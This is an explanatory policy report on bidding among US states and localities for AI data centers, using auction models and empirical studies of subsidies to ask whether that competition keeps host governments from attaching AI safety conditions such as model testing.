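# How subsidy competition for AI data centers affects who can govern AI compute

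## Data centers, incentives and the powers of a host government

Subsidy competition is bidding among governments for a private investment that could go to any of several places. American states, counties and cities have long bid for factories with tax breaks, cheap land and fast approvals. They now do the same for data centers, including the very large ones in which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. AI compute means the specialized chips that do this work and the buildings that house them. The United States has about 75 percent of the AI compute, by performance, in the worldwide dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

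Unlike an AI model, which its owner can copy to another state or country, a data center stays in one state, one county and often one city. These host governments each have some say over whether and how a company builds there, so each could in principle ask for something in return, possibly including safety testing of the AI on the site. The worry about subsidy competition is that governments won't ask, for fear of losing the project to a rival that asks for less.

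### What an AI data center needs

An AI data center is a group of large buildings full of computers, plus the equipment that powers and cools them. Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that serves OpenAI, covers 875 acres. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the site's cost at $32 billion for construction and computing equipment, and its electricity demand at one gigawatt, about the same as Seattle's. Epoch AI expects US AI data centers to need a total of 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027.

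A cabinet-sized rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips and then expel the heat outdoors. Some operators do this by evaporating water, while others use air-cooled chillers, which reuse far more of it.

How freely a company can choose a site depends mostly on its location needs. According to Epoch AI, power determines where AI data centers go, and distance from users matters little because a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, also ranks power first but places fiber-optic connections nearly as high, with water, disaster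 risk, land, permitting and taxes further down. The accounts differ partly because Ma covers all kinds of data centers, some of which need to be close to their users.

Power supply is not entirely fixed either. In Ma's county data for 2010 to 2024, growth in data center floor area is associated with new generating capacity nearby, which suggests that power plants are sometimes built in response to data centers. The year-by-year estimates are too imprecise to show when the new capacity arrives, and the data don't cover most of the gigawatt sites, which came later.

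### Why a tax break on servers is worth so much

Most of the cost of a data center is equipment. Walczak's *State Taxation of Data Centers* models a $1 billion facility for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes sales taxes on business purchases in general. The building shell costs $225 million and the equipment costs $775 million, three quarters of which is for servers and chips.

Buildings, cooling plant and electrical gear last twenty years or more. Servers wear out or become outdated much sooner. Walczak gives a replacement cycle of five to six years for ordinary cloud computing and often three for AI. A state that taxes server purchases therefore collects again at every replacement. At the average combined state and local rate of 7.52 percent, the model facility would owe $58.3 million in its first year, compared with an annual pre-tax profit of $33 million, and $9.7 million each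 year after that. The $9.7 million assumes that servers last five years, and the same calculation with a three-year cycle gives about $15.5 million.

Of the twelve locations that Walczak compares, only Santa Clara, California, taxes these purchases. State and local taxes there total $86.8 million in the first year, compared with $2.2 million in Charlotte, North Carolina. These figures measure how much a company could save. Walczak infers that such savings also change where companies build, because data centers have spread to places like Nebraska and Wyoming. But those states also have cheap land and cool weather, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from that of taxes.

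Washington State illustrates how much replacement can matter. Its lawmakers have ended the tax exemption for replacement servers, a change the governor's office expected to raise $60 million a year. Ending the remaining exemption, on new servers and installation labor, would raise a little over $25 million, according to Robinson (2026), in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*.

Electricity is a small part of a data center's cost. In a separate Epoch AI cost model, a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The model's inputs for power use and price imply an electricity bill of roughly $600 million, or 7 percent of the $8.5 billion total. A company in a hurry thus has more reason to care whether a place can deliver a gigawatt soon than whether it can offer a slightly lower price.

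### The main incentives and who grants them

The sales tax exemption is the most common incentive, and state legislatures grant it by statute. It typically covers building materials, servers and their replacements, racks and cabling, according to *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, by the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First. Miller's *State Responses to Data Center Growth* (2026), a presentation for the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), found that 32 of 37 state programs require a minimum investment, ranging from $5 million to $500 million. Seventeen programs also require between five and fifty jobs. A state exemption usually waives the local share of the tax as well, according to AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives*. A county can therefore lose revenue through a decision it had no part in.

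The number of states that subsidize data centers depends on the definition. Miller's count of 37 states with dedicated incentives dates from February 2026, and by April the NCSL count was 38, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the subsidies, counts 40 states that give some kind of subsidy. *Incentivizing the Digital Future*, from the trade publication Data Center Frontier, reached 42 in 2025 by including states that have no sales tax. For late 2026, 38 to 40 is a fair figure. Several legislatures trimmed their programs during the year, and Maine repealed all of its subsidies.

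Property tax abatements are mostly local. Abilene gave the Stargate site an 85 percent discount on its property taxes, and Taylor County signed its own abatement, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported. Often the company agrees to make a smaller fixed payment instead, called a payment in lieu of taxes. Some states grant abatements themselves. The Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development (2026) offers a 75 percent cut in the tax on equipment and a 2 percent sales tax rate for ten or twenty years. For the ten-year version, a company must, within five years, invest $25 million and employ ten Nevada residents full time at or above the statewide average wage.

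Cities and states also supply land. Waterloo, Iowa, offered a developer tax breaks and a site for one dollar (Miklian 2026, *Data Center Constructions in the United States*). Utilities can provide cheap power through special rates, and legislatures can lower its cost through tax exemptions. Miller counts eleven states that exempt data centers' electricity from sales tax. The federal government gives companies a large tax break by letting them deduct the full cost of servers in the year they buy them, but it applies in every state and so plays no part in the bidding between them.

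Meta's data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, involves both state and local tax incentives. *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (2025) reports that company representatives told state officials early in 2024 that the project would not go ahead without a sales tax exemption on servers. The legislature then created one, open to any project that qualifies. Meta negotiated its property tax terms directly with the parish, without state involvement, according to WRKF's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026). For the project's second phase, Meta can earn a 60 percent property tax reduction by creating 300 well-paid permanent jobs by 2032, and an 80 percent reduction once it reaches 500, according to KPEL, a local radio station.

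A legislature that wants to attach a condition to a sales tax exemption must write it into the law for every recipient, while a parish or county can negotiate one with a single company.

### What a host government controls, and what it does not

Zoning and building permits belong mainly to cities and counties. How much they can require of a project depends on the local code. AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use* explains that in many places data centers are a "by-right" use, meaning that officials must approve any project that fits the zoning and cannot add conditions. Under a conditional use permit, officials can set requirements and refuse a project that fails to meet them. The penalty for a breach may still be trivial, such as the $1,000 fine in Benton County, Arkansas.

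Tax agreements are contracts, so a government can write a company's promises into them, along with a clawback, which makes the company repay the subsidy if it breaks those promises. States regulate utilities through commissions, which oversee the rates and terms on which utilities serve very large customers. Legislatures can add rules. Texas, for example, requires such customers to join a program for managing their demand. A state can also pass laws that override those of its cities and counties, which is called preemption.

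Other powers over AI do not depend on where the servers are. A market-access rule binds a company because it does business in a place. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that sell AI systems or models in the EU even if they are based elsewhere, so moving a data center from Virginia to Texas does not exempt a company from it. The U.S. federal government controls exports of advanced chips, using licenses to decide who may buy them and in which countries. Competition between states for data centers does not weaken either of these powers.

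A host government often deals with a company that builds the data center but does not develop the AI. At Abilene, Crusoe and its investors put up the buildings and leased them to Oracle, a cloud company, for OpenAI's use. A city's agreement with the builder binds OpenAI only if the leases pass its terms down. Some builders apply for permits before they have a tenant.

### Community conditions and safety conditions

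A community condition is a requirement about local effects, such as noise, water, jobs or electricity bills. In September 2025 the township board in Saline, Michigan, voted four to one against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data center, and the developer sued. According to the AI Now Institute, the developer agreed in the settlement to use only 250 acres, set up a fund to restore the land if the data center closes, and give the community $14 million for farmland preservation, local investment and fire services.

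A safety condition is a requirement about the AI that a company develops or runs at the site, such as testing models, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or giving government evaluators access. Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed in January 2025, attached such a condition to its offer of federal land for AI data centers. Its terms called for companies to sign an agreement under which the government's AI Safety Institute could help evaluate the models at the site for national security risks. President Trump revoked the order that July. Under the order, the federal government was acting as a landlord that could offer land in any of several states, unlike a county trying to win a project from a neighboring state.

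A host government may want both kinds, but they burden companies in different ways and require different expertise. A county employs people who can read a noise study, but it is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge a test of a model's ability to help build a weapon.

### The argument under test

The claim that subsidy competition keeps host governments from making AI safer rests on four steps:

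1. Companies that build data centers can take them elsewhere.
2. Governments therefore bid against each other to get them.
3. The bidding uses up the room that a government would have had for conditions.
4. Without the bidding, some governments would have imposed safety conditions.

All four have to hold. The first two are the best known and the easiest to overstate.

AI data centers are unusually mobile because distance matters little to them, but their need for power that is available quickly makes them less so. Companies make many statements about mobility, but these are self-interested. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned in E&E News that states that repeal exemptions create "significant uncertainty" for investors, and Meta had an interest in calling its project a non-starter. Tracing where refused projects go would provide better evidence, but Miklian,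 who inventoried 2,191 American projects, leaves that to later research.

The spread of incentives to 38 or more states and the records of individual deals are good evidence of bidding. They are weaker evidence that the bidding has to continue. Miklian argues that a threat to build elsewhere works on officials who want the project. Where residents get few jobs and officials don't want the facility, the officials get what they want if the company leaves. The repeals and local bans of 2026 are a test of this argument.

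In theory, bidding for data centers can reduce a host government's room to impose conditions. If a site is worth more to a company than its next-best choice, the host can claim part of the difference through taxes or through conditions that cost the company money, but a subsidy gives some of it back. Studies of factories whose runner-up location is known help measure this difference, audits of data center programs estimate how many projects would have come without the subsidy, and contracts record what governments obtained. Nevada and Richland Parish both attached job requirements to their tax breaks, so bidding does not eliminate every condition. A government can even use a tax break to impose a condition, since the company accepts the terms when it takes the money.

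The last step is the hardest to establish because it concerns something that did not happen. A safety condition may be missing because competition removed it, because the government had no legal power to impose it, or because nobody asked for it. Statutes and court rulings are evidence of legal power, while bills, ordinances and hearing records are evidence of whether anyone asked. An early hint comes from a zoning guide by the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry. The guide lists what localities should make applicants disclose: water, noise, energy, emissions, tax breaks, company names, jobs and the displacement of residents. It does not list testing of AI models, and it leaves harmful uses of AI to separate laws. The most informative cases are governments that have stopped bidding. By Miklian's count, local governments in 445 counties had adopted restrictions on data centers by October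 2026. If a council is willing to lose a project, fear of losing it cannot explain why the council's rules leave out AI safety.

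## How bidding affects the terms a government can set: theory

The most a government can ask of a company depends on what the company could get at its next-best site. Economists often model this competition as an auction in which governments bid for a company's project. Black and Hoyt's *Bidding for Firms* (1989) and Martin's *Bidding for Firms* (2000) set out early versions. Slattery's *Subsidy Competition as an Auction* (2023) fits the model to the large deals that American states make for factories and headquarters. With one small addition, the model shows how much a condition can cost a company before the company chooses another site.

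### The auction

The company runs the contest by shortlisting sites, often with consultants' help, contacting the governments there, and telling each one when a rival has offered more. North Carolina's internal reports on one of its job grants, for example, record how many other states were competing and what they offered. The bids keep rising until only one bidder is left, as in an art auction.

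In 2008 Volkswagen chose Chattanooga, Tennessee, for a new plant and received more than $550 million in subsidies. Alabama had offered at least $400 million. Officials in both states denied a bidding war, but Alabama's governor said that at some point in an auction "you don't want to be the one with your hand in the air" (Furusawa, Hori and Wooton, *A Race beyond the Bottom*, 2013).

A company goes where its profit and subsidy together are highest, so a place where it would earn more can attract it with a smaller subsidy. Georgia, for example, got a DaimlerChrysler plant for $320 million although South Carolina had offered $346 million.

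Three quantities describe each place:

- p is the profit the company expects there before any subsidy.
- v is the government's willingness to pay, meaning the most it would give to have the project.
- c is what the government's conditions cost the company.

Slattery counts the effect of regulations as part of profit. If we write that effect as a separate term, c, we can see how a condition affects the bidding.

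A government stops bidding when the subsidy reaches v. The runner-up, r, can therefore offer the company at most p(r) + v(r) − c(r). The winner, w, only has to match that:

subsidy(w) = [p(r) + v(r) − c(r)] − [p(w) − c(w)]

The winner will pay this as long as it is no more than v(w). Rearranging the terms gives the limit on its conditions:

c(w) − c(r) ≤ [p(w) + v(w)] − [p(r) + v(r)]

The right-hand side is the winning margin, which limits how much more the winner's conditions can cost the company than the runner-up's. Up to that limit, every extra dollar of cost to the company adds a dollar to the subsidy. Taxes work the same way. *Bidding for Firms*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of Slattery's research, estimates that one extra percentage point of corporate tax adds $11 million to the subsidy for an average-sized factory.

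When two identical places bid, the winning margin is zero, so the company collects the whole gain from the project and neither place can impose a condition that the other does not.

Governments also bid by waiving conditions. Furusawa and colleagues report that the Philippines offered General Motors free land, tax cuts and tariff cuts to attract its Asian manufacturing base, but Thailand won by dropping its local-content rules for the entire car industry. Wisconsin's deal with the electronics maker Foxconn included exemptions from state environmental regulations. Slattery (2022) could not put a dollar value on these exemptions in *Bidding for Firms*, so the published size of a subsidy can understate what a government gave up.

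### A worked example

Suppose a company is choosing between two places, W and R. It would earn $900 million at W and $870 million at R. W is willing to pay $150 million for the project, and R is willing to pay $160 million.

| Case | R's best offer to the company | Subsidy W must pay | What W keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 1,030 | 130 | 20 |
| W imposes a condition costing 15 | 1,030 | 145 | 5 |
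| W imposes a condition costing 30 | 1,030 | 160, more than W will pay | Nothing; the company goes to R |
| Both impose a condition costing 30 | 1,000 | 130 | 20 |
| Ready power lifts profit at W to 1,200 | 1,030 | None; W could charge 170 | 320 |

In the third case W could offer the company at most 900 + 150 − 30 = 1,020, which is less than R's 1,030. If R imposes the same condition, the company can't avoid the cost of the condition by choosing R. W pays 130 again, and the company bears that cost. But R has a reason to drop the condition, because without it R wins the project.

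The last case supposes that W can deliver electricity much sooner than R. Even with no subsidy, W can now impose conditions that cost the company up to 170. If W also pays its full 150 in subsidy, the limit rises to 320. Many governments cannot legally charge a single company a special tax, but they can use conditions to collect some of that 170.

In the same example, if subsidies were banned, the company would compare 900 with 870, so W could impose a condition costing up to 30, compared with 20 when both places bid. But a ban can also lower the limit. If R were willing to pay only 100, W's limit would be 80 with bidding and 30 under a ban. The more dependable effect of a ban is to shift the cost of the condition from W, which covers it through a larger subsidy when places bid, to the company.

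In real contests, the margin is less certain than the table suggests. Officials learn about rival offers largely from the company, which gains if they overestimate those offers. They may also not know what the project is worth to their government. Furusawa and colleagues note that in earlier auction models this kind of uncertainty can lead governments to bid more than the expected benefit.

The auction model also fits a negotiated property tax deal better than a sales tax exemption, because an exemption's conditions apply to every project, whatever its margin. If a condition costs each company 15, the state keeps the projects with margins above 15 and loses the rest. Legislators therefore have to worry about losing the projects with the smallest margins, even if the biggest project would have accepted the condition.

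### Why safety conditions are harder to sustain than community conditions

The example has treated conditions only as a cost, but many also benefit residents, which raises what the government is willing to pay. Suppose W's residents value a noise limit at 25 and it costs the company 15. W can pay 15 more in subsidy and come out 10 ahead, so the bidding gives W no reason to drop the condition.

Now suppose W requires the company to test its AI models for dangerous abilities. The cost is again 15, and the benefit to the whole country is 1,000. If W has one percent of the country's population, its residents get 10 of that. W would still keep 15 from winning the project with the condition, but it would keep 20 without it. A government that counts only its own residents' gains will therefore leave the condition out, and the country will lose a net benefit of 985.

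This follows from what goes into a state's willingness to pay. Slattery's list includes tax revenue, demand for local services, other firms that may follow and higher house prices, minus the costs of congestion and of raising the money. All of these effects occur inside the state.

The loss of a project is also local, because if the company moves from W to R, W gives up the revenue and jobs while the country still gets its data center. Refusing a project protects W's residents less from dangerous models than from noise. If a noisy data center goes to R, W avoids the noise, but if a company trains a dangerous model at R instead of W, the people of W face the same risk as before.

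A national government would count the full 1,000, and its runner-up would be another country. State and local officials may also care about people beyond their borders, or want to be known for acting first, and either motive would make them value a safety condition more.

Competition is an unlikely reason for a missing safety condition when the host has a large margin and the condition would cost the company little. With a margin of 20, W can easily require something that costs the company 1, such as giving a regulator the results of tests that the developer already runs. The true cost may be higher than it looks, though, because a developer that expects other states to copy the rule may resist it as if it applied everywhere.

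### The case that competition works well

Some economists think competition among governments produces sensible standards. Oates and Schwab's *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988) models local officials who set a tax on capital and an environmental standard, and who want to attract investment because it raises wages. If residents are identical workers and decide by majority vote, they set the tax at zero and tighten the standard until the benefit of slightly cleaner surroundings equals the cost.

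Likewise, residents in the example pay for the noise limit through a larger subsidy, so they adopt it when it is worth more to them than it costs. On this view, a weak local standard may just mean that residents prefer the money to a stricter standard.

Bidding can also send a project to a place that needs it more. In an example from Slattery's 2022 paper, a firm would earn $10 million in State 1, which values having the firm at $3 million. It would earn $7 million in State 2, which values having it at $7 million. Without subsidies, the firm picks State 1, and the firm and the state together gain $13 million. With bidding, State 2 wins by paying just over $6 million, and the combined gain is $14 million. But State 2 keeps less than $1 million of that and the firm gets the rest, whereas State 1 would have kept $3 million without subsidies.

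Most states have exempted servers from sales tax, which resembles the model's prediction of a zero tax on capital. Data centers fit the model's assumptions less well. They employ few people for the money invested, so they do little to raise local wages. Residents also differ in what they want, since a farmer who sells land to the developer is unlikely to want the same noise limit as a neighbor who will hear the cooling fans. Oates and Schwab find that standards become distorted when residents differ or when the tax on capital is above zero. For instance, a county that collects property tax on each new building has a reason to relax its standards to attract more buildings.

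The favorable result also concerns local environmental quality, which affects the voters who choose the standard. It may not hold for a condition that mostly protects people elsewhere.

### Racing to attract a plant, or to repel one

Markusen, Morey and Olewiler's *Noncooperative Equilibria in Regional Environmental Policies When Plant Locations are Endogenous* (1995) describes two opposite kinds of competition between regions, both harmful. In its model, a firm sells to two regions and can run a plant in each, serve both from a single plant, or shut down. Production pollutes the region where it happens. Each region sets the pollution tax or standard that is best for itself, given the other's policy.

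If residents mind the pollution only moderately, each region fears losing the plant, and the two usually undercut each other's taxes or standards. If residents mind it a great deal, each region wants the plant in the other, and both keep raising their taxes or standards, possibly until the firm leaves the market.

In the auction, the second race begins when a government's willingness to pay falls below zero. Suppose R's residents turn against the data center and would need 20 in compensation to accept it. R's best offer drops to 870 − 20 = 850. W no longer has to pay a subsidy and could charge the company 50, so its winning margin grows from 20 to 200. A place that still wants data centers therefore gains bargaining power when its rivals start refusing them.

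If W's residents also turn against the project and want 40 in compensation, the company can still pay W 50 and build there, earning 850. The company drops the project only if the compensation demanded in every location exceeds the profit.

The last step is less likely for AI compute than for a factory. In the model, shipping costs give the firm a reason to produce near its customers. An AI company can serve customers from almost any distance, so it may keep selling to residents of places that drive it out.

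Under this theory, a change in residents' views can turn competition to attract data centers into competition to keep them out, which would explain why the same county might offer tax breaks one year and ban data centers the next. The theory gives little reason to expect AI safety conditions in either kind of competition. Officials who want to keep a data center out will tighten requirements on water, noise and electricity, because the county avoids those harms if the data center is built elsewhere.

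### Bargaining after the building is up

The theories discussed so far concern a company's choice of site. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon argued that power shifts to the host government after that choice. A foreign company can invest in many countries, so it gets generous terms at the start. Once it has sunk its money into a mine or an oil field, it cannot move the investment, and the government can raise taxes, add conditions or seize the property. Scholars call this the obsolescing bargain.

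In the example, suppose that leaving W after construction would cost the company 200 in abandoned buildings and delay. W's margin would then grow from 20 to 220. A government that could not impose a condition at the start might be able to do so two years later.

Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, report that Vernon's idea fitted the nationalizations of mines and oil fields in the 1970s but fitted manufacturing much less well, where investments were smaller and easier to move and companies kept bringing new technology that the host country wanted. Even in mining, companies could protect themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing.

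In Mexico's car industry, by contrast, the government was strongest when foreign carmakers wanted to enter the market, and the companies gained power as they became part of the local economy.

A data center falls between a mine and a factory in how easily its owner can move it. In Walczak's model facility, about 42 percent of the cost goes on the shell, cooling and electrical equipment, which would be hard to move. The rest goes on servers and chips, which a company can truck to another building if it has one with enough power. The company can also install their replacements there. The host government therefore has lasting leverage over less than half the investment.

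Economists have modeled this kind of repeated choice. In King, McAfee and Welling's *Industrial Blackmail* (1993), a firm holds a new auction in every period. *Competition for FDI with Vintage Investment and Agglomeration Advantages* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2009) models two countries competing for a series of foreign investments, each of which lasts two periods and cannot move. Each country must charge old and new investments the same tax. The country that already has an investment has a reason to charge more, because that investment cannot leave. The other country has no old investment, so it loses no revenue from one by charging less. As a result, old investments tend to pay more tax than new ones, and the country that won last time is more likely to lose the next investment than to win it.

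Applied to data centers, the model predicts that a county can tighten its terms after construction, but risks losing the next generation of servers or the next phase of building. The risk is smaller for replacement servers than for a new campus, since the old site already has a shell and a power connection. Companies that plan to expand have more leverage because they can threaten to build elsewhere. Richland Parish offered Meta a large property tax reduction for the second phase of a project even after winning the first.

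Another weakness of safety conditions is that a developer may be able to avoid them by moving work elsewhere. A noise limit applies to the building, but a rule about testing AI models applies to the work done inside it. Konrad and Kovenock describe a model by Eckhard Janeba in which a multinational company builds spare capacity in several countries so that it can shift production away from any that raises its taxes. An AI developer with spare capacity in another state could do the same with a training run and use the first site for work that the rule does not cover. But spare capacity costs money, and a developer short of chips and power may not have any. Barton's *Government Collusion in Janeba's Model of Multijurisdictional Tax Competition* shows that governments can sustain an agreement on tax rates that limits spare capacity and raises their revenue.

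A host government can sign away its later advantage. According to *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain*, investment treaties now protect foreign companies from unwanted renegotiation, so governments have to get the first contract right and provide for future events in it. A county that grants a twenty-year tax abatement with no room for new terms may be in a similar position.

Because companies replace servers often, a state legislature that grants the sales tax exemption for a few years at a time can still seek new terms at each renewal. But if a condition costs a company more than the exemption saves on replacement servers, the company would do better to give up the exemption and pay the tax.

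## Statistical evidence from bidding wars for factories

The winning margin depends on the company's profit in each place and what each government was willing to pay, neither of which outsiders can observe. In *Bidding for Firms* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025), Cailin Slattery, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated both from data on plants, their subsidies and, when a newspaper or trade magazine reported them, the places that lost.

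### How a losing bidder reveals what companies want

Slattery collected about 400 subsidy deals from 2002 to 2017. The average company promised 1,400 jobs and received $150 million over ten years, according to the summary in Microeconomic Insights. Most of the deals came from the Good Jobs First subsidy database, and Slattery searched news articles, press releases and state documents to identify the other bidders. In a 2022 draft, Slattery kept only deals worth more than $5 million that had evidence of a contest and a known runner-up in the United States. Just over half were for factories, and most of the others were for offices, warehouses and research sites.

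The median subsidy was about $60 million, and the cost per promised job ranged from $15,000 at the 10th percentile to $522,000 at the 90th. The number of jobs explained only about a tenth of the variation in subsidies. Chemical plants most resembled data centers, with an average of 314 jobs, $1.9 billion of investment and a subsidy of $936,000 per job, but there were only 15 of them.

Comparing deals that share a runner-up reveals what companies value. In an example from the summary, two identical car plants go to Alabama and Ohio, and South Carolina is the runner-up both times. Alabama pays $100 million and Ohio pays $140 million. If the only difference between the two winners is Alabama's right-to-work law, which bars contracts that require workers to pay union fees, the law must be worth $40 million to a carmaker.

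Real places differ in many ways at once, so Slattery does the same thing statistically:

1. Each deal gives one equation, the auction model's formula for the winner's subsidy. Slattery writes profit as a weighted sum of local features, such as taxes, wages and the share of residents with degrees, and finds the weights that best fit all the deals.
2. The weights give an estimate of the company's profit at the runner-up and of the runner-up's willingness to pay. Together these make the second-highest total in the contest. Since Slattery usually knows how many places competed, a standard statistical formula turns the pattern of second-highest totals into the pattern for all bidders.
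3. Subtracting profits from the totals leaves a range of values that states place on winning.
4. Slattery then reruns the contests without subsidies, so that each company picks the most profitable place on its shortlist.

In about 25 contests, the loser's offer became public. The correlation between those offers and the model's estimates of what the losers would pay was 0.82, which supports the estimates.

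The weights can be used to express local features in subsidy dollars. In the published estimate, a state has to offer $11 million more in subsidy to offset one more point of corporate tax, which is about 7 percent of the average deal. A place where the share of college graduates is six points higher can win a high-tech factory with $36 million less. In many contests, a state could therefore have afforded to impose a condition that cost a manufacturer as much as a point of tax, but not in a close contest where it had already bid nearly all it was willing to pay. The tax figure is uncertain, since the 2022 draft put it at $5.3 million with a standard error of $3.5 million.

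### Who gains from the bidding

Without subsidies, about half of the companies would have built somewhere else. They would have earned more there, but those places would have valued them slightly less. Slattery finds that a subsidy ban would cut about 4 percent from the sum of company profits and the value states place on the projects.

The split of the gains between companies and states matters more for setting conditions than the total gain. States paid companies $40 billion, and bidding raised the value of the projects to the winning states by $13 billion, so states as a group ended up about $27 billion worse off than if nobody had offered a subsidy. Companies gave up some profit by going to less suitable places, but less than $13 billion, because the combined gain to companies and states was positive. They therefore kept at least $27 billion of the $40 billion. States could otherwise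 have kept that money, or used part of it to get companies to accept terms they disliked.

In every version of the paper, most or all of the benefit from bidding goes to the companies. The estimate of the total gain has varied more, from 30 percent in one earlier version to 3.2 percent in the 2022 draft and 4.3 percent in the final version.

Slattery also concludes that a truce among states would be hard to sustain. Under a truce, many states in the Midwest and South would lose most of the companies they had attracted with subsidies, while New York, California, Texas and Virginia would keep all of theirs or gain more. In the 2022 draft, Alabama wins 11 manufacturing contests with subsidies and would win only 6 without them. States like Alabama therefore have good reason to refuse a truce, even though states as a group would benefit. A truce would matter little to the most distressed places,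 because companies rarely shortlist them.

A subsidy ban might favor different states when the projects are data centers. Texas and Virginia do well in the simulated ban because manufacturers and service companies like their workers, roads and suppliers. AI developers care more about power, so Slattery's estimates cannot be used to predict which states would keep data centers under a ban.

### What the model takes for granted

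The model assumes that each state knows exactly what a project is worth to it. A state therefore never pays more than that, and bidding can never make the total smaller. Slattery acknowledges that this builds a gain from competition into the method. The data determine only the size of the gain and who gets it.

In the 2022 draft, the gain disappears if states overestimate a project's value by only 6 percent. If they overestimate by 35 percent, the projects are worth less in total than the subsidies. Good Jobs First, which opposes most such subsidies, thinks errors of this size are likely. It cites research by Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland showing that most estimates of indirect jobs ignore the rise in local wages and prices when a large employer arrives. Accounting for these increases cuts the usual job multiplier by about a quarter.

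Companies also pay consultants to find sites and negotiate incentives, often with a percentage of the subsidy. When Slattery includes a conservative estimate of these fees, the published gain falls from 4.3 percent to 1.2 percent.

Another assumption is that companies report rival offers truthfully. Officials told Slattery that many agencies ask companies to document their claims about other places. If companies still mislead states, or shortlist sites that have no chance in order to push up the price, the winner pays more than it needs to. When Slattery instead assumed that winners bid close to the full value they place on winning, the results barely changed. Companies still got all the gain, and the total rose by 3.5 percent.

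The simulation of a ban also holds everything else fixed. Under a real ban, a state that lost companies might keep competing in other ways, such as cutting its corporate tax or spending more on roads and training.

The model may fit the largest AI data centers least well. The 2022 draft excludes factory deals above $1 billion and service deals above $400 million when estimating the model, which is why the subsidies total $40 billion rather than the $60 billion that 400 deals at $150 million would imply. Tax breaks for the largest data centers can exceed both limits. If sales tax were the same share of investment as in Walczak's model facility, a sales tax exemption for a site as costly as Stargate Abilene would be worth about $1.9 billion in the first year.

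### Studies that find subsidies move fewer companies

If half of subsidized companies would go elsewhere under a ban, incentives have a large effect on location. Most other research finds a smaller effect. In *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), Bartik, an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies of the but-for share, the share of subsidized projects that would not have come without the subsidy. He concludes that typical incentives are decisive for between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive them.

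That range is wide because the studies have different flaws. Bartik grouped them by the likely direction of their errors, and the Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?* gives the median for each group. The median was 23.5 percent for studies that probably overstate the effect, which were the majority, zero for those that probably understate it, and 3.4 percent for those with no obvious bias. At 3.4 percent, the average incentive costs more than it returns, while at 12.7 percent, the median for all the studies, it slightly more than pays for itself.

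*Government Incentives and Firm Location Choices* (Kim 2020) also models the bidding as an auction but reaches a different conclusion from Slattery. Kim's data include 117,300 awards from the Good Jobs First database, with a median of $70,000. In the model, each state makes a single offer without seeing the others, and a company's choice also depends on factors that no state can observe. For most states, raising an offer by 10 percent raises the chance of winning by less than 10 percent. If states stopped competing, 84 percent of companies would still choose the same state.

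Slattery attributes most of the gap to the samples, since Kim's includes many small awards that companies get without a contest. Kim thinks the different models are the more likely cause. One of Kim's figures partly supports Slattery's explanation, because the 84 percent of companies that would not have moved received only 16 percent of the incentive money. That would mean most of the money went to companies that did respond, which is hard to reconcile with Kim's conclusion that the incentives are mainly transfers with little effect on location.

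Evidence from smaller contests is consistent with Kim's overall result. Mast (2020) modeled competition among localities in New York State for businesses that might move between them. According to Slattery's 2022 draft, Mast found that ending the tax breaks would hardly change where businesses went, possibly because these were smaller firms tied to one area.

At the other extreme, Bartik, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of State and Local Incentives*, studied very large incentives for 50 large clean energy projects, mostly battery, electric vehicle and alternative fuel plants. They put the median probability that a project needed its incentives at 78 percent. They chose projects with good information on incentives, so the 50 may not be typical even of large plants. RMI, which promotes clean energy, helped pay for the report.

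| Source | Projects | Size of incentive | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Awards of all sizes | $70,000 median | 16 percent would choose another state if no state offered incentives |
| Bartik | 30 earlier studies | Typical | 2 to 25 percent would not have come without the incentive |
| Slattery | About 400 contested deals | $150 million average | About half would go elsewhere if no state offered subsidies |
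| Bartik and colleagues | 50 clean energy projects | $580 million average | Median project had a 78 percent chance of needing its incentives |

The table shows the pattern we would expect if larger incentives move more companies, but its rows do not all measure the same thing. Kim and Slattery ask what would happen if every state stopped offering incentives. The but-for share is about one state withdrawing its offer while the others keep theirs, which is closer to the situation of a host government deciding whether to impose a condition alone.

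Slattery's model and Bartik's review conflict on whether subsidies are needed to win companies. The model assumes that the winning state always pays just enough to beat the runner-up, so it would lose the company without the subsidy. Bartik finds that most subsidies were not needed. The samples may explain part of the conflict, because Slattery chose deals in which rivals had actually competed. Another possible reason is that officials often overpay because they believe a company's threat to go elsewhere.

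If Bartik is right about ordinary deals, most governments could have attached more conditions than they did without losing the project. A company that would have come without a $10 million subsidy would also have come with the subsidy and a condition that cost it $10 million. But officials can't tell which companies these are. A government that attaches the condition to every deal keeps most of the projects but loses some of those that would have come only because of the subsidy, and the lost projects are much more visible than the unnecessary payments.

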